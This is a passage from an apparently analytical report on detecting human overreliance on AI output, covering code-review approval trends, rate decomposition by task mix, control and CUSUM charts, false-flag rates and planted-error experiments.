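Even a perfect score would not show harm, because the program's labels record only when a reviewer wrote a comment, not whether the reviewer missed a defect. A reviewer might write differently later on after moving from testing to security, learning the project's conventions or growing tired of explaining a rule. Yu and colleagues found that later comments differed from earlier ones more than they would if each reviewer's comments were shuffled. But people often write several comments about one change, so comments made close together tend to resemble each other even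 if the reviewer's style isn't changing. The mix of topics also shifted as reviewers gained experience.

The method probably wouldn't give much warning either. Changes in approval rates helped predict later changes in how often comments referred to specific code, while the evidence for the reverse was weak, so a manager watching approvals would have seen the shift first. To build a detector of harmful habituation, researchers would need examples of reviewers missing defects they used to catch.

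### What recalibration and habituation each predict

Other evidence could separate the two explanations better than approvals and comments can.

| Evidence | If reviewers are recalibrating | If reviewers are habituated | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped defects, meaning faults that remain in merged code | Steady or falling as scrutiny falls | Rising, unless the code improves enough to compensate | Partly, but not for the same reviewers over time |
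| Risky changes | Scrutiny falls where mistakes are rare or cheap, and holds up elsewhere | Scrutiny falls on risky and routine changes alike | Only by comparing types of change, not by following them over time |
| The weeks after a model release | Approvals rise once a better model proves itself, and scrutiny returns after a worse one | Approvals keep rising with experience, whichever model wrote the code | No |

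Escaped defects are the most useful of the three because they measure the harm directly. Approval is a poor substitute. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and developers merged, concludes that a merge does not reliably reflect code quality.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later repairs to merged changes in popular projects, using the same public dataset as *Habituation at the Gate*. Within 30 days, 3.7% of AI-written changes and 2.3% of human-written ones needed a fix. When changes were compared only within the same project, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). By June 2025, reviewers were approving AI-written changes more readily even though those changes seem to have needed repair more often than human-written ones, which fits habituation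 better than recalibration.

Other results are less clear. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, measured how often developers reverted (undid) changes within 90 days. The rate was 11.5% for human-written changes, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 12.5% for GitHub Copilot and 14.5% for Devin. In *Habituation at the Gate*, approvals rose by 9.1 percentage points among Copilot's reviewers but only 1.8 among Codex's. If approvals followed reliability, we might expect them to have risen more for Codex. But *Habituation at the Gate* had only 51 reviewers for Codex, and a low average revert rate doesn't show that an agent was improving.

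AI-written changes that get more review don't reliably need fewer fixes. Across all projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within the same project, though, changes with more review activity were more likely to need a fix, and review time made no detectable difference. Difficult changes probably attract more discussion and contain more mistakes.

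These studies compare AI-written changes with human-written ones, or one agent with another. To test habituation, researchers need to know whether more defects escaped as the same reviewers became less thorough. The closest evidence comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of changes with written human feedback fell there from 39% to 21%, but found no rise in the share of changes that were reverts.

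Existing data may allow a better test. The 400 reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* gave about 3,800 approvals, and researchers could compare what share of the changes approved early and late needed a fix within 30 days. If each approval concerned a different merged change and 4.5% of the early ones needed a fix, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting a rise to about 6.5% but could easily miss a smaller one. A rise would be strong evidence of harm. If the rate stayed the same, reviewers might still be catching a smaller share of mistakes, because the code itself could have improved.

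Some evidence suggests that developers take risk into account. In projects that merged changes without human review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of AI-written changes to tests had no review, compared with 41% of those that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the range was only 8% to 14%. The researchers suggest that projects choose which AI-written changes to review by how risky they seem. That would be sensible, but the figures don't show whether scrutiny later fell as much for bug fixes as for tests. A team could start by skipping review only for low-risk changes and gradually do the same for riskier ones.

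A model release would best separate the two explanations if the new version were worse than the old one. Both predict more approvals after a better model arrives, but after a worse one, only reviewers who are recalibrating should become stricter as they notice more mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose gradually rather than in sudden steps, but this doesn't clearly favour habituation, because they ordered the reviews by each person's experience, not by date. If a release reached one reviewer at their tenth review and another at their hundredth, its effect would look gradual even if both reacted immediately. A study by He and colleagues examined three model releases but measured developers' output, not their scrutiny. It also found that developers took months to adopt each new model, so researchers would need to know which model wrote each change, not just when the model came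 out.

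## Separating a change in behaviour from a change in the mix of tasks

Before asking whether people have recalibrated or become habituated, an organisation has to establish that their behaviour has changed. A change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall rate at which people accept AI output without checking it, even if they treat each kind of task as they did before. It can also hide that people have become much less careful with the most important work.

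### An overall rate that misleads in both directions

Suppose an organisation's staff accept 70% of low-stakes AI outputs unchecked and 20% of high-stakes ones, and that half the outputs are low-stakes at first. Agarwal and colleagues found a gap nearly this wide between how often AI-written changes to tests and AI-written bug fixes went unreviewed.

| | Low-stakes share of outputs | Low-stakes outputs accepted unchecked | High-stakes outputs accepted unchecked | Overall rate |
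|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Later, if low-stakes work grows | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Later, if low-stakes work shrinks and people check high-stakes work less | 20% | 70% | 35% | 42% |

When low-stakes work grows, the overall rate rises by 15 percentage points, even though nobody has changed how they work. High-stakes outputs that nobody checks fall from 100 to 40 in every 1,000 outputs.

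When low-stakes work shrinks, the overall rate of unchecked outputs falls by three points, even though unchecked high-stakes outputs rise from 100 in every 1,000 to 280. If the system is no more reliable on high-stakes work than before, and the stakes justified the old level of checking, the change is harmful and the overall rate doesn't show it.

### Splitting the change into two parts

Demographers have long had the same problem. A country's death rate can rise while people of every age become healthier, because a larger share of its people are old. In 1955, Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the make-up of the population and a part due to the rates within each group. Das Gupta's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, applies it to the American birth rate, which fell from 19.4 births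 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.9 in 1988. Lower birth rates among people of the same age and sex accounted for 2.9 points of the 3.5-point fall, and changes in the population's mix of ages and sexes accounted for the other 0.6.

For AI use, the groups are decision contexts. Let w be a context's share of all outputs and r the share of its outputs that people accept unchecked, with 0 marking the earlier period and 1 the later one. For each context, calculate

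mix part = (w₁ − w₀) × (r₀ + r₁) ÷ 2

within-context part = (r₁ − r₀) × (w₀ + w₁) ÷ 2

and add up each part across all the contexts. The two totals always sum to the change in the overall rate.

When low-stakes work grows to 80%, it adds 0.3 × 70 = 21 points to the mix part, and high-stakes work subtracts 0.3 × 20 = 6, for a total of 15 points. The within-context part is zero because neither rate changed, so the whole rise comes from the change in mix.

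When low-stakes work shrinks to 20% of outputs, its mix part is −0.3 × 70 = −21 points. The mix part for high-stakes work is 0.3 × 27.5 = 8.25 points, where 27.5 is the average of its two rates, 20 and 35. The total mix part is therefore −12.75 points. The within-context part comes entirely from high-stakes work, which averaged 65% of outputs, and equals 15 × 0.65 = 9.75 points. The overall rate fell by three points only because the change in mix more than offset a large decline in checking.

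Other versions of the formula give different results. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes one that weights the change in rates by the new mix instead of the average mix. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, weight the change in rates by the old mix and the change in mix by the old rates, which leaves a third part for the effect of both changing at once.

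| Version, applied to the fall from 45% to 42% | Mix part | Within-context part | Joint part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of the two periods | −12.75 | +9.75 | None |
| Old rates for the mix part, new mix for the within-context part | −15 | +12 | None |
| Old rates and old mix | −15 | +7.5 | +4.5 |

Das Gupta prefers averages, arguing that the joint part appears only because the analyst has arbitrarily chosen the earlier period as the standard. Wang and colleagues keep the joint part because it shows whether the two changes reinforce or offset each other. In their study of how far generative AI could speed up the tasks in American job advertisements, the joint part accounted for 9% of the movement since mid-2023 for advertisements overall, but 22% for junior jobs.

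The joint part is also worth an organisation's attention because, in the example, its 4.5 points come from people checking less in the same kind of work that is growing. Checking declines in all three versions here, but the versions won't always point in the same direction. If acceptance rises in some contexts and falls in others, the sign of the within-context part can depend on which mix is used. Publishing the rate for each context alongside any summary is therefore safer.

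### The answer depends on how contexts are drawn

A change within one context may be a shift in the mix of two smaller ones. Suppose high-stakes work includes easily reversed decisions, where staff accept 50% of outputs unchecked, and hard-to-reverse decisions, where they accept 10%. If easily reversed decisions make up a quarter of high-stakes work, the combined rate is 20%. If their share grows to five-eighths, the combined rate rises to 35%. Analysing the two types separately would then remove the decline in checking that the formula found, because staff treat each type as they always did.

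Finer contexts can also reveal a change that broad ones hide. If reversible decisions instead shrank to a tenth of high-stakes work, and the share of irreversible ones that staff accepted unchecked rose from 10% to about 17%, the combined rate would stay at 20%. Das Gupta notes that adding another characteristic to the analysis does not always reduce the part due to rates, so an analyst can't assume that a finer breakdown will always shrink the apparent change in behaviour.

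Wang and colleagues show how much the grouping can matter in real data. They grouped jobs by occupation, industry and seniority, and attributed 52% of the movement since mid-2023 to changes in which jobs employers advertised. When they repeated the analysis within each sector, which removed the effect of hiring moving between sectors, that part shrank, while the part due to changes within comparable jobs stayed about the same size.

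Splitting contexts further eventually leaves too few cases in each. If a context has 50 outputs a month and people accept 20% of them unchecked in the long run, the monthly figure will often vary between 14% and 26% by chance. The best contexts are therefore broad enough to measure but narrow enough that the mistakes within each are about equally harmful, easy to spot and easy to reverse.

The organisation should also define contexts by the task, not by how people handle it. If it counted work as high-stakes only when somebody had asked for a second review, work would be counted as low-stakes once people stopped asking. The decline in scrutiny would then look like a change in the mix of tasks. The same would happen if a team under pressure began to label risky work as routine.

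Some contexts have no earlier rate to compare with. Wang and colleagues included only groups of jobs that appear in both periods, and found that this barely affected the overall trend. The same restriction could make a large difference for AI use. If the software team first lets an AI system change payment code in the second year, leaving out that context would exclude the riskiest work. The team would do better to report new contexts separately, with their share of outputs and their acceptance rate.

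A change in the mix of tasks can also be harmful in itself. Staff who start giving an AI system high-stakes decisions they used to make themselves are relying on it more, even if they check its answers as carefully as before. In the example, growth in high-stakes work from 50% to 80% of outputs would by itself raise the number of unchecked high-stakes outputs from 100 in every 1,000 to 160. The mix part of the formula is still negative, because people check high-stakes work more than low-stakes work, so the new mix lowers the overall acceptance rate. A negative mix part therefore doesn't show that the new mix makes the organisation safer.

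### Changes in who uses the system

The high-stakes rate could also rise from 20% to 35% without any existing staff becoming less careful. Suppose newcomers accept 50% of high-stakes outputs unchecked and handle half of the high-stakes work. If existing staff still accept 20%, the combined rate is 35%. The harm is just as real, but the organisation should train the newcomers instead of looking for a reason why everyone became less careful.

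Analysts can find this out by treating groups of users the same way as contexts, or by following the same people over time. Following the same people removes the effect of newcomers but not of changes in those people's work, so the analysis needs to break the data down by both user group and task. Five kinds of work and four groups of users already give 20 rates to track.

Fast growth makes the comparison harder. After Claude Code's user base doubled in early 2026, at least half of its users were new and had no earlier behaviour to compare with. Studying only established users would show whether their behaviour had changed, but would miss most of the new ones.

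### A year of rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) checked for a change in the mix of tasks in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded belief that they are under surveillance, tell them whether their partner is a bad person, or write every word of their messages to that partner. The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which may or may not lead to harm.

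The researchers screened out purely technical conversations, such as those about writing or reviewing code, so their study does not measure overreliance at work. An engineer who merged the chatbot's code without reading it, for example, would not normally count. The study still shows how much an analyst can learn by separating topics, and what remains unknown afterwards.

In a week of ordinary conversations from December 2025, language models rated about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with below 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations. If a tenth of all conversations switched from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points, even if the rate within each topic stayed the same.

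Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. They analysed 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025, with almost exactly the same number from each month except the last, which was incomplete. Growth in the number of users therefore couldn't raise the figures just by adding conversations.

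The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The six riskiest topics, which included mental health and personal relationships, all grew as a share of all rated conversations. But the rate also rose within these topics, so the change in topics could not explain the whole increase. The researchers did not calculate how much of the increase came from the change in topics and how much from the higher rate within them.

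In months when mental health made up a larger share of the conversations, the rate within that topic also tended to be higher (a correlation of 0.92). For software development, the correlation between share and rate was −0.92. Since software's share was falling, this suggests that the rate was rising there too, and that the increase was not confined to the riskiest topics.

Sharma and colleagues still could not identify the cause. The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up gradually over several months. Users also seemed more vulnerable in later conversations. They may have become more willing to talk about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the same people were changing.

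Changes in which conversations people rate could also have changed the sample. As models improve, fewer people complain about basic failures, so every other kind of conversation becomes a larger share of the sample. This can happen within a topic, so analysing each topic separately doesn't remove the effect. The share of thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If the only change was that some of these complaints disappeared, the share of every other kind of conversation would grow by about a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%. That is probably too little to explain a sharp increase. But the people who gave a thumbs up may also have changed, and we couldn't tell from these percentages.

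A rise in potential harm also does not establish a matching rise in actual harm. Signs that users had acted on false beliefs or regretted following the chatbot's advice became more common in the summer of 2025, then less common towards the end of the period. These signs leave out anyone who never noticed the harm or never returned to the conversation to mention it.

Das Gupta warns that the parts of the formula describe associations and do not identify what causes them. This limitation also applies when an organisation uses the formula to study unchecked acceptance. A positive within-context part shows that people are accepting more outputs of the same kind without checking them, but this may be because the system has improved.

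### Why a rising count needs a denominator

Sharma and colleagues sampled the same number of conversations each month, which gave them a fixed total to compare with. Counts of AI incidents have no such total, so the rising number and sustained share of overreliance incidents that Ibrahim and colleagues reported do not give a rate per use.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 million | 8 million |
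| All reported incidents | 100 | 400 |
| Incidents involving overreliance | 10 | 40 |
| Overreliance as a share of incidents | 10% | 10% |
| Overreliance incidents per million uses | 10 | 5 |

The number of incidents quadruples, their share stays the same and the rate per use halves. Judging whether people are becoming less careful requires the rate per use, but even that could fall because people had started using AI mainly for low-stakes tasks, or because journalists had lost interest in reporting its mistakes.

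The share of incidents that involve overreliance can also change because the mix of incidents changes. Ibrahim and colleagues did not count scams that used AI-generated voices or videos as overreliance. If such scams became more common, overreliance would make up a smaller share of all incidents even if nobody checked AI output more carefully.

The labels are also uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues counted an incident as overreliance only if all three language models labelled it that way, which gave 147 cases out of 1,339, or about 13 a year. When one of the researchers labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' labels, the labels matched for 78. The researcher rejected about 30% of the cases the models labelled as overreliance. With so few cases a year, a few wrong labels could create or hide a change from one year to the next. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough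 to describe the general trend, but not to test whether the rate changed at a particular time.

An organisation can choose a better denominator for its own records, because it knows how often its staff use AI and for what. For example, it could divide the number of mistakes that got through in payment code by the number of AI-written changes to that code, instead of by all AI outputs. It should also keep the raw count, because if use grows eightfold and the rate of serious mistakes halves, there are still four times as many serious mistakes.

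## Where to set an alarm, and how often it will be wrong

Once an organisation tracks unchecked acceptance separately in each decision context, it has to decide how large a rise is worth investigating. There is little official guidance on this. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, where participants asked how to set baselines and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review (NIST, 2026). Hospitals have a similar problem when they watch for rises in surgical deaths or unnecessary scans, and organisations can use the same charts to track how people use AI.

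### Unusual, harmful or against the rules

A threshold can mark a change too large to put down to chance, a level of reliance that leads to bad outcomes, or a limit that managers have chosen.

| Threshold | Example | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|
| Change alarm | Unchecked acceptance is further from its usual level than chance would explain | Something has probably changed |
| Outcome limit | People accept more than 15 wrong outputs unchecked in every 1,000 | Mistakes are doing more damage than the organisation decided to tolerate |
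| Policy limit | Nobody may merge a change to payment code unread | Someone has broken a rule |

A team can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* (Inadomi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a policy limit that urology practices in Michigan set for themselves, which was to scan fewer than 10% of the prostate cancer patients who didn't need a bone scan. The overall rate was 5.9%. A practice that rose from 5.9% to 9% might set off a change alarm while staying within the limit. A practice that had always scanned 12% of these patients would break the limit every year, but a change alarm based on its own history would not go off.

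A change alarm can't show harm by itself, because it compares people only with their own past. The Mayo Clinic charts how often radiologists accept, reject or send back the results of some of its AI systems. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that the count of responses to one system, which measures body composition, once rose far above its upper limit. A new user had been responding to that system's results by mistake while trying to use another system. The clinic improved its training materials, but the alarm wasn't caused by anyone trusting AI too much.

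Even a real rise in agreement can be hard to interpret. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a month-long study, people's agreement with the AI in conversation rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. They did better with the AI's help, so some of the extra agreement may have been justified. But their independent reasoning didn't measurably improve, which would worry someone who thinks the harm is lost skill.

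An outcome limit addresses harm, but setting one requires evidence of how reliance and harm are connected in that kind of work. The offloading-score threshold was an attempt to provide that evidence for programmers' understanding of their own code. A policy limit doesn't need this evidence. If the rule is that someone must read every payment change, one unread change breaks it, even on a small team.

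### What a control chart can detect

A control chart plots a rate over time between two limits, which mark how far chance alone is likely to move it. For a baseline rate p and a sample of n reviews, the usual limits are three standard errors either side of the baseline:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a team normally accepts 20% of outputs unchecked, and the organisation samples 400 of the team's reviews each month. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400), or two percentage points, so limits set three standard errors from the norm are 14% and 26%. With 25 reviews a month, the standard error is eight points and the upper limit is 44%.

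| Reviews a month | Limits around a 20% baseline | Chance of an alarm in any month if the true rate rises to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% to 44% | 12% |
| 100 | 8% to 32% | About 70% |
| 400 | 14% to 26% | Over 99% |

If the team with 25 reviews accepted 35% of outputs unchecked, the chart would take eight months on average to give an alarm. This method therefore rarely works for small teams, and an individual's record is usually smaller still. Inadomi and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated a typical urology practice, with 26 relevant patients a quarter. An ordinary control chart took an average of 23 quarters, or almost six years, to detect a near doubling in the rate of unnecessary scans, from 5.9% to 11.4%.

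Combining several months gives a larger sample but delays the result. The small team would need 16 months to collect 400 reviews, and a rise in the last two months would barely change the total. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, make this criticism of combining surgical results over time.

Narrower limits would catch more real changes but also produce more false alarms. If nothing has changed, a monthly rate has about a 0.27% chance of falling outside limits set at three standard errors, and about a 4.6% chance at two. An organisation with 100 stable teams takes 1,200 readings a year, so it should expect about three false alarms at three standard errors and about 55 at two. Half of those 55 would be apparent rises in unchecked acceptance, which is more than two false warnings a month. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide for hospital managers, advises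 against the narrower limits because acting on chance variation wastes time and effort.

The right balance depends on what happens after an alarm. In *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017) consider one false alarm per 10,000 patients suitable for published death rates, but accept more for a hospital's internal checks on how staff work. Similarly, 55 false alarms a year may be tolerable if each only leads a manager to read ten recent reviews, but three may be too many if each leads to a formal investigation.

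Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 40,000 reviews a month, the limits would be 19.4% and 20.6%, and an ordinary holiday or deadline could move the rate further than that. *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes* (Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues, 2013) explains that the standard formula allows for chance within each month but not for normal differences between months. Charts that allow for both have wider limits. The same correction matters for a team with 400 reviews if a few people do most of them, since one person's busy week can affect dozens of reviews at once.

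### Catching a slow drift

Habituation would probably raise unchecked acceptance gradually, and a control chart that judges each month separately is poor at detecting gradual change. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses from month to month. For the team with 400 reviews, the organisation could ignore the first percentage point above the 20% baseline and add the rest to a running total:

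new total = old total + this month's rate − 21

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero, so earlier good months can't hide a later rise. The organisation investigates when the total passes ten. At these settings, the CUSUM chart gives false alarms about as rarely as the ordinary chart.

Suppose the team's rate rises by half a point every month.

| Month | Rate | Added this month | Running total |
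|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 22% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 23% | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 24% | 3 | 10.5 |

The CUSUM chart gives an alarm in month 8, and the ordinary chart gives one in month 13, when the rate passes its limit of 26%. Chance variation would often push a single month over that limit sooner, so the real difference would be smaller. The CUSUM chart's advantage is clearer when a modest rise persists. If the rate jumped to 23% and stayed there, the CUSUM chart would take about six months on average to give an alarm, and the ordinary chart about 14.

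CUSUM charts also gave earlier alarms in hospital data. Neuburger and colleagues charted deaths after bowel surgery at one hospital, where the CUSUM chart gave an alarm in month 9 and an ordinary chart in month 13. The ordinary chart gave its alarm only because of an extra rule that treats eight readings in a row on the same side of the baseline as a signal. In Inadomi and colleagues' simulation, CUSUM charts detected the doubling in about seven quarters, compared with 23 for an ordinary chart. A weighted average that gives recent quarters more influence took 5.5 quarters, and doctors could read it more easily because it is still a rate, not an abstract total.

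A CUSUM chart works only if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose the organisation compares each month with the average of the previous three. If the rate rises by half a point a month, it is always one point above that average. The CUSUM chart ignores the first point of any gap, so it adds nothing to its running total, and the ordinary chart needs a gap of about six points to give an alarm. After two years, the team would accept 32% of outputs unchecked, and neither chart would have given an alarm except by chance.

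The chart can also allow for the mix of tasks. In the version Neuburger and colleagues describe, each case changes the total by an amount that depends on how surprising the case is. If the chart is set to detect a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of high-stakes outputs accepted unchecked, each output accepted unchecked adds 0.41 to the total and each checked output subtracts 0.13. For low-stakes work, where people normally accept 70% unchecked, the same proportional rise in the odds means that an unchecked output adds only 0.13 and a checked one subtracts 0.41. A busy month of low-stakes work therefore doesn't set off the alarm by itself. The correction isn't perfect, though. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, tried more than 100,000 scenarios for heart surgery and found that a changing mix of patients still considerably affected the number of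 false alarms.

### A trial with eight X-ray readers

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) used CUSUM charts to track people's reliance on AI. They asked four readers at each of two NHS trusts to accept or reject an AI system's findings on chest X-rays. Each reader judged 18 X-rays per session, in ten sessions over three months.

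At one trust, agreement with the AI stayed at around 72%. At the other, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth in the researchers' statistical model (p = 0.020). But none of the eight readers crossed the limits on their own CUSUM chart. One at the second trust came close to the upper limit, while another agreed with the AI less and less.

The two results don't conflict, because the model combined four readers and each chart covered only one. With 18 cases and a baseline of 70%, an ordinary control chart would have had an upper limit of 102%, so even a reader who accepted everything would not have set off an alarm.

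Luis and colleagues write in the abstract that the rise suggests "evolving automation bias", but they are rightly more cautious in the discussion. They did not check whether the AI's findings were correct, so they acknowledge that the readers may have learned when to rely on it. The readers at the second trust were also fitting the sessions around clinical duties, while those at the first had dedicated time. The trial shows that a hospital can collect this kind of record, but it does not yet show that an alarm based on the record would identify readers who miss more disease. Luis and colleagues did not choose thresholds for escalating a concern, which they leave to future work.

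### Why most flagged people would not be overreliant

Managers may want to know which individuals rely on AI too much. Suppose 3% of an organisation's 10,000 users do, and a test based on all users' records flags 80% of those people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the rest (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliant | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not overreliant | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
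| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 1,210 flagged people, or about 20%, are overreliant. The test wrongly flags only a tenth of the people who aren't overreliant, but that group is so large that the false alarms far outnumber the real cases. These figures are invented and probably overstate the test's accuracy, since nobody has yet shown that a test based on usage records can identify overreliant people this well.

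Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. This test classifies 89.7% of users correctly, while a test that flagged nobody would classify about 97% correctly. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an AI system grades 100 clinical notes for safety. It agrees with doctors on 95 but misses all five unsafe notes.

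Testing more often raises the chance that a person will be wrongly flagged. If monthly results were independent, a person who was never overreliant would have a 72% chance of at least one flag within a year. In practice, false flags would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those whose work needs little checking. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but the test would be more unfair to those who were.

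An organisation therefore shouldn't discipline people, or restrict their access to AI, because of a flag. It could reasonably use flags to decide whose work to look at next. A second, independent test that was equally good would flag 192 of the 240 overreliant people and 97 of the other 970, so about two-thirds of those flagged twice would be overreliant. But the second test has to use different evidence, because someone who approves changes quickly after discussing them with a colleague will look careless in every analysis of approval times.

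The same test is more useful where overreliance is common. In a department where 30% of people were overreliant, 77% of flags would be correct. This is a reason to look for teams with a problem before looking for individuals.

Flags can also help to estimate how common overreliance is without identifying anyone. The estimate is

(share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

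With 12.1% flagged, this gives (0.121 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.7, or 3%. The answer depends heavily on the specificity. If the test cleared only 89% of people who weren't overreliant, it would flag about 13.1% of users. An analyst who still assumed 90% would estimate that 4.4% were overreliant, and could mistake a small change in the test's performance for a rise of nearly half in overreliance.

### When a new model arrives

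A new model can change the error rate and people's normal behaviour at the same time. Suppose the organisation keeps its change alarm at 26% unchecked acceptance and its outcome limit at 15 wrong outputs accepted unchecked per 1,000.

| | Accepted unchecked | Share of those that are wrong | Wrong outputs accepted unchecked per 1,000 | Change alarm? | Over the outcome limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
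| Before the release | 20% | 5% | 10 | No | No |
| Better model, people check somewhat less | 35% | 2% | 7 | Yes | No |
| Better model, people check far less | 60% | 4% | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Worse model, people check as before | 20% | 10% | 20 | No | Yes |

If people sensibly check somewhat less, the old baseline gives an alarm every month, and managers will soon ignore it. Resetting the baseline to 35% stops these false alarms. But if people check far less, resetting the baseline to 60% makes the harm look normal. The outcome limit separates the two cases, and it also catches the worse model, which never sets off the change alarm.

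People may well check a worse model no more carefully than they checked the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance. People and an AI system together can also do worse after an update that makes the system more accurate overall. In experiments reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), people learned which kinds of case a system got wrong and then received such an update. If the update introduced new kinds of error, their joint performance fell, then settled again as they gained experience with the updated system. The first weeks after a release are therefore a poor basis for a new baseline.

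NHS England and NHS Improvement tell managers to recalculate limits only if the change is statistically significant, has an identifiable cause and has lasted long enough. In their example, which uses data from dice, an impatient manager recalculates the limits after four readings and then gets three false alarms. A reluctant manager never recalculates them and so misses a later decline.

Those rules need an addition for AI use. The dice stood for successful treatments, where a higher number is better, but a rise in unchecked acceptance could be good or bad. An organisation should therefore reset the baseline only if the work is also within its outcome limit. Similarly, the Mayo Clinic may widen the range of scans it treats as normal for an AI system once the system has performed adequately on the new kind of scan.

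Waiting for a lasting change is difficult when models change every few months. A team that waits for eight monthly readings may have another model before it has a baseline. Weekly samples of 100 would provide eight readings in two months, but the limits around a 20% baseline would widen from 14% and 26% to 8% and 32%. The outcome limit has the large advantage of not needing a new baseline after each release.

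Its weakness is that someone has to find out how many unchecked outputs were wrong. If reviewers check 100 of them and find five mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With 20% of outputs accepted unchecked, that means about 3 to 23 accepted mistakes per 1,000 outputs, so the team could be well below or well above the limit of 15. The organisation would need a larger sample, at least in its high-stakes work, before concluding that it could safely check a new model less.

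Using another AI system to find the mistakes would be cheaper, but that system can change too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of AI-written medical notes in which a new instruction to the AI grader raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Such a change could push a team over its outcome limit even if the notes and the people reading them stayed the same. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend regularly re-grading a fixed set of cases that doctors have already labelled, to see whether the grader has changed. They also recommend having doctors review new cases, because the fixed set can't show whether the grader still works on current patients.

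## Usage logs or planted errors: which detects overreliance

To apply an outcome limit, an organisation has to find the mistakes that people accepted. This is easier if it plants mistakes itself, because it then knows where they are and can see who catches them. Usage logs are cheaper and cover all the work, but they can't show whether a person would have caught a mistake. Planted errors can, but the organisation needs many of them to get a useful result, and that result applies only to similar mistakes.

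### What logs leave out

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The person used the output | Whether they would have rejected a wrong one |
| Edits | The person changed the text or code | Whether they corrected a mistake or only the style |
| Time spent | The output was on screen for four minutes | Whether they were reading it |
| Source checks | The person opened a cited page | Whether they compared it with the claim |

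A person who approves a correct output leaves the same record whether or not they read it, as with code reviews. Recording people's checks helps only a little. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants did extra checks in nearly every case but still missed most of the silent defects.

Finer details of behaviour might reveal more. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people from two universities three tasks to do with a chatbot instructed to make plausible mistakes and defend them if challenged. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of planted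 mistakes left in the final answer, out of 11 possible mistakes in the summary and 20 in the trip. For the ranking, they measured how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. Of the 154 groups, they kept 54 whose overreliance scores were similar in separate test data. Eighteen of these had unusually high or low overreliance, and the researchers used them to identify five patterns.

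| Behaviour | Task | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | No such pattern | Scrolled through the task page before doing anything else |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
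| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly to obvious places and pasted long passages | Moved to particular words and changed them |
| Pausing before a question | Ranking | Paused for a long time, then asked follow-up questions | No such pattern |

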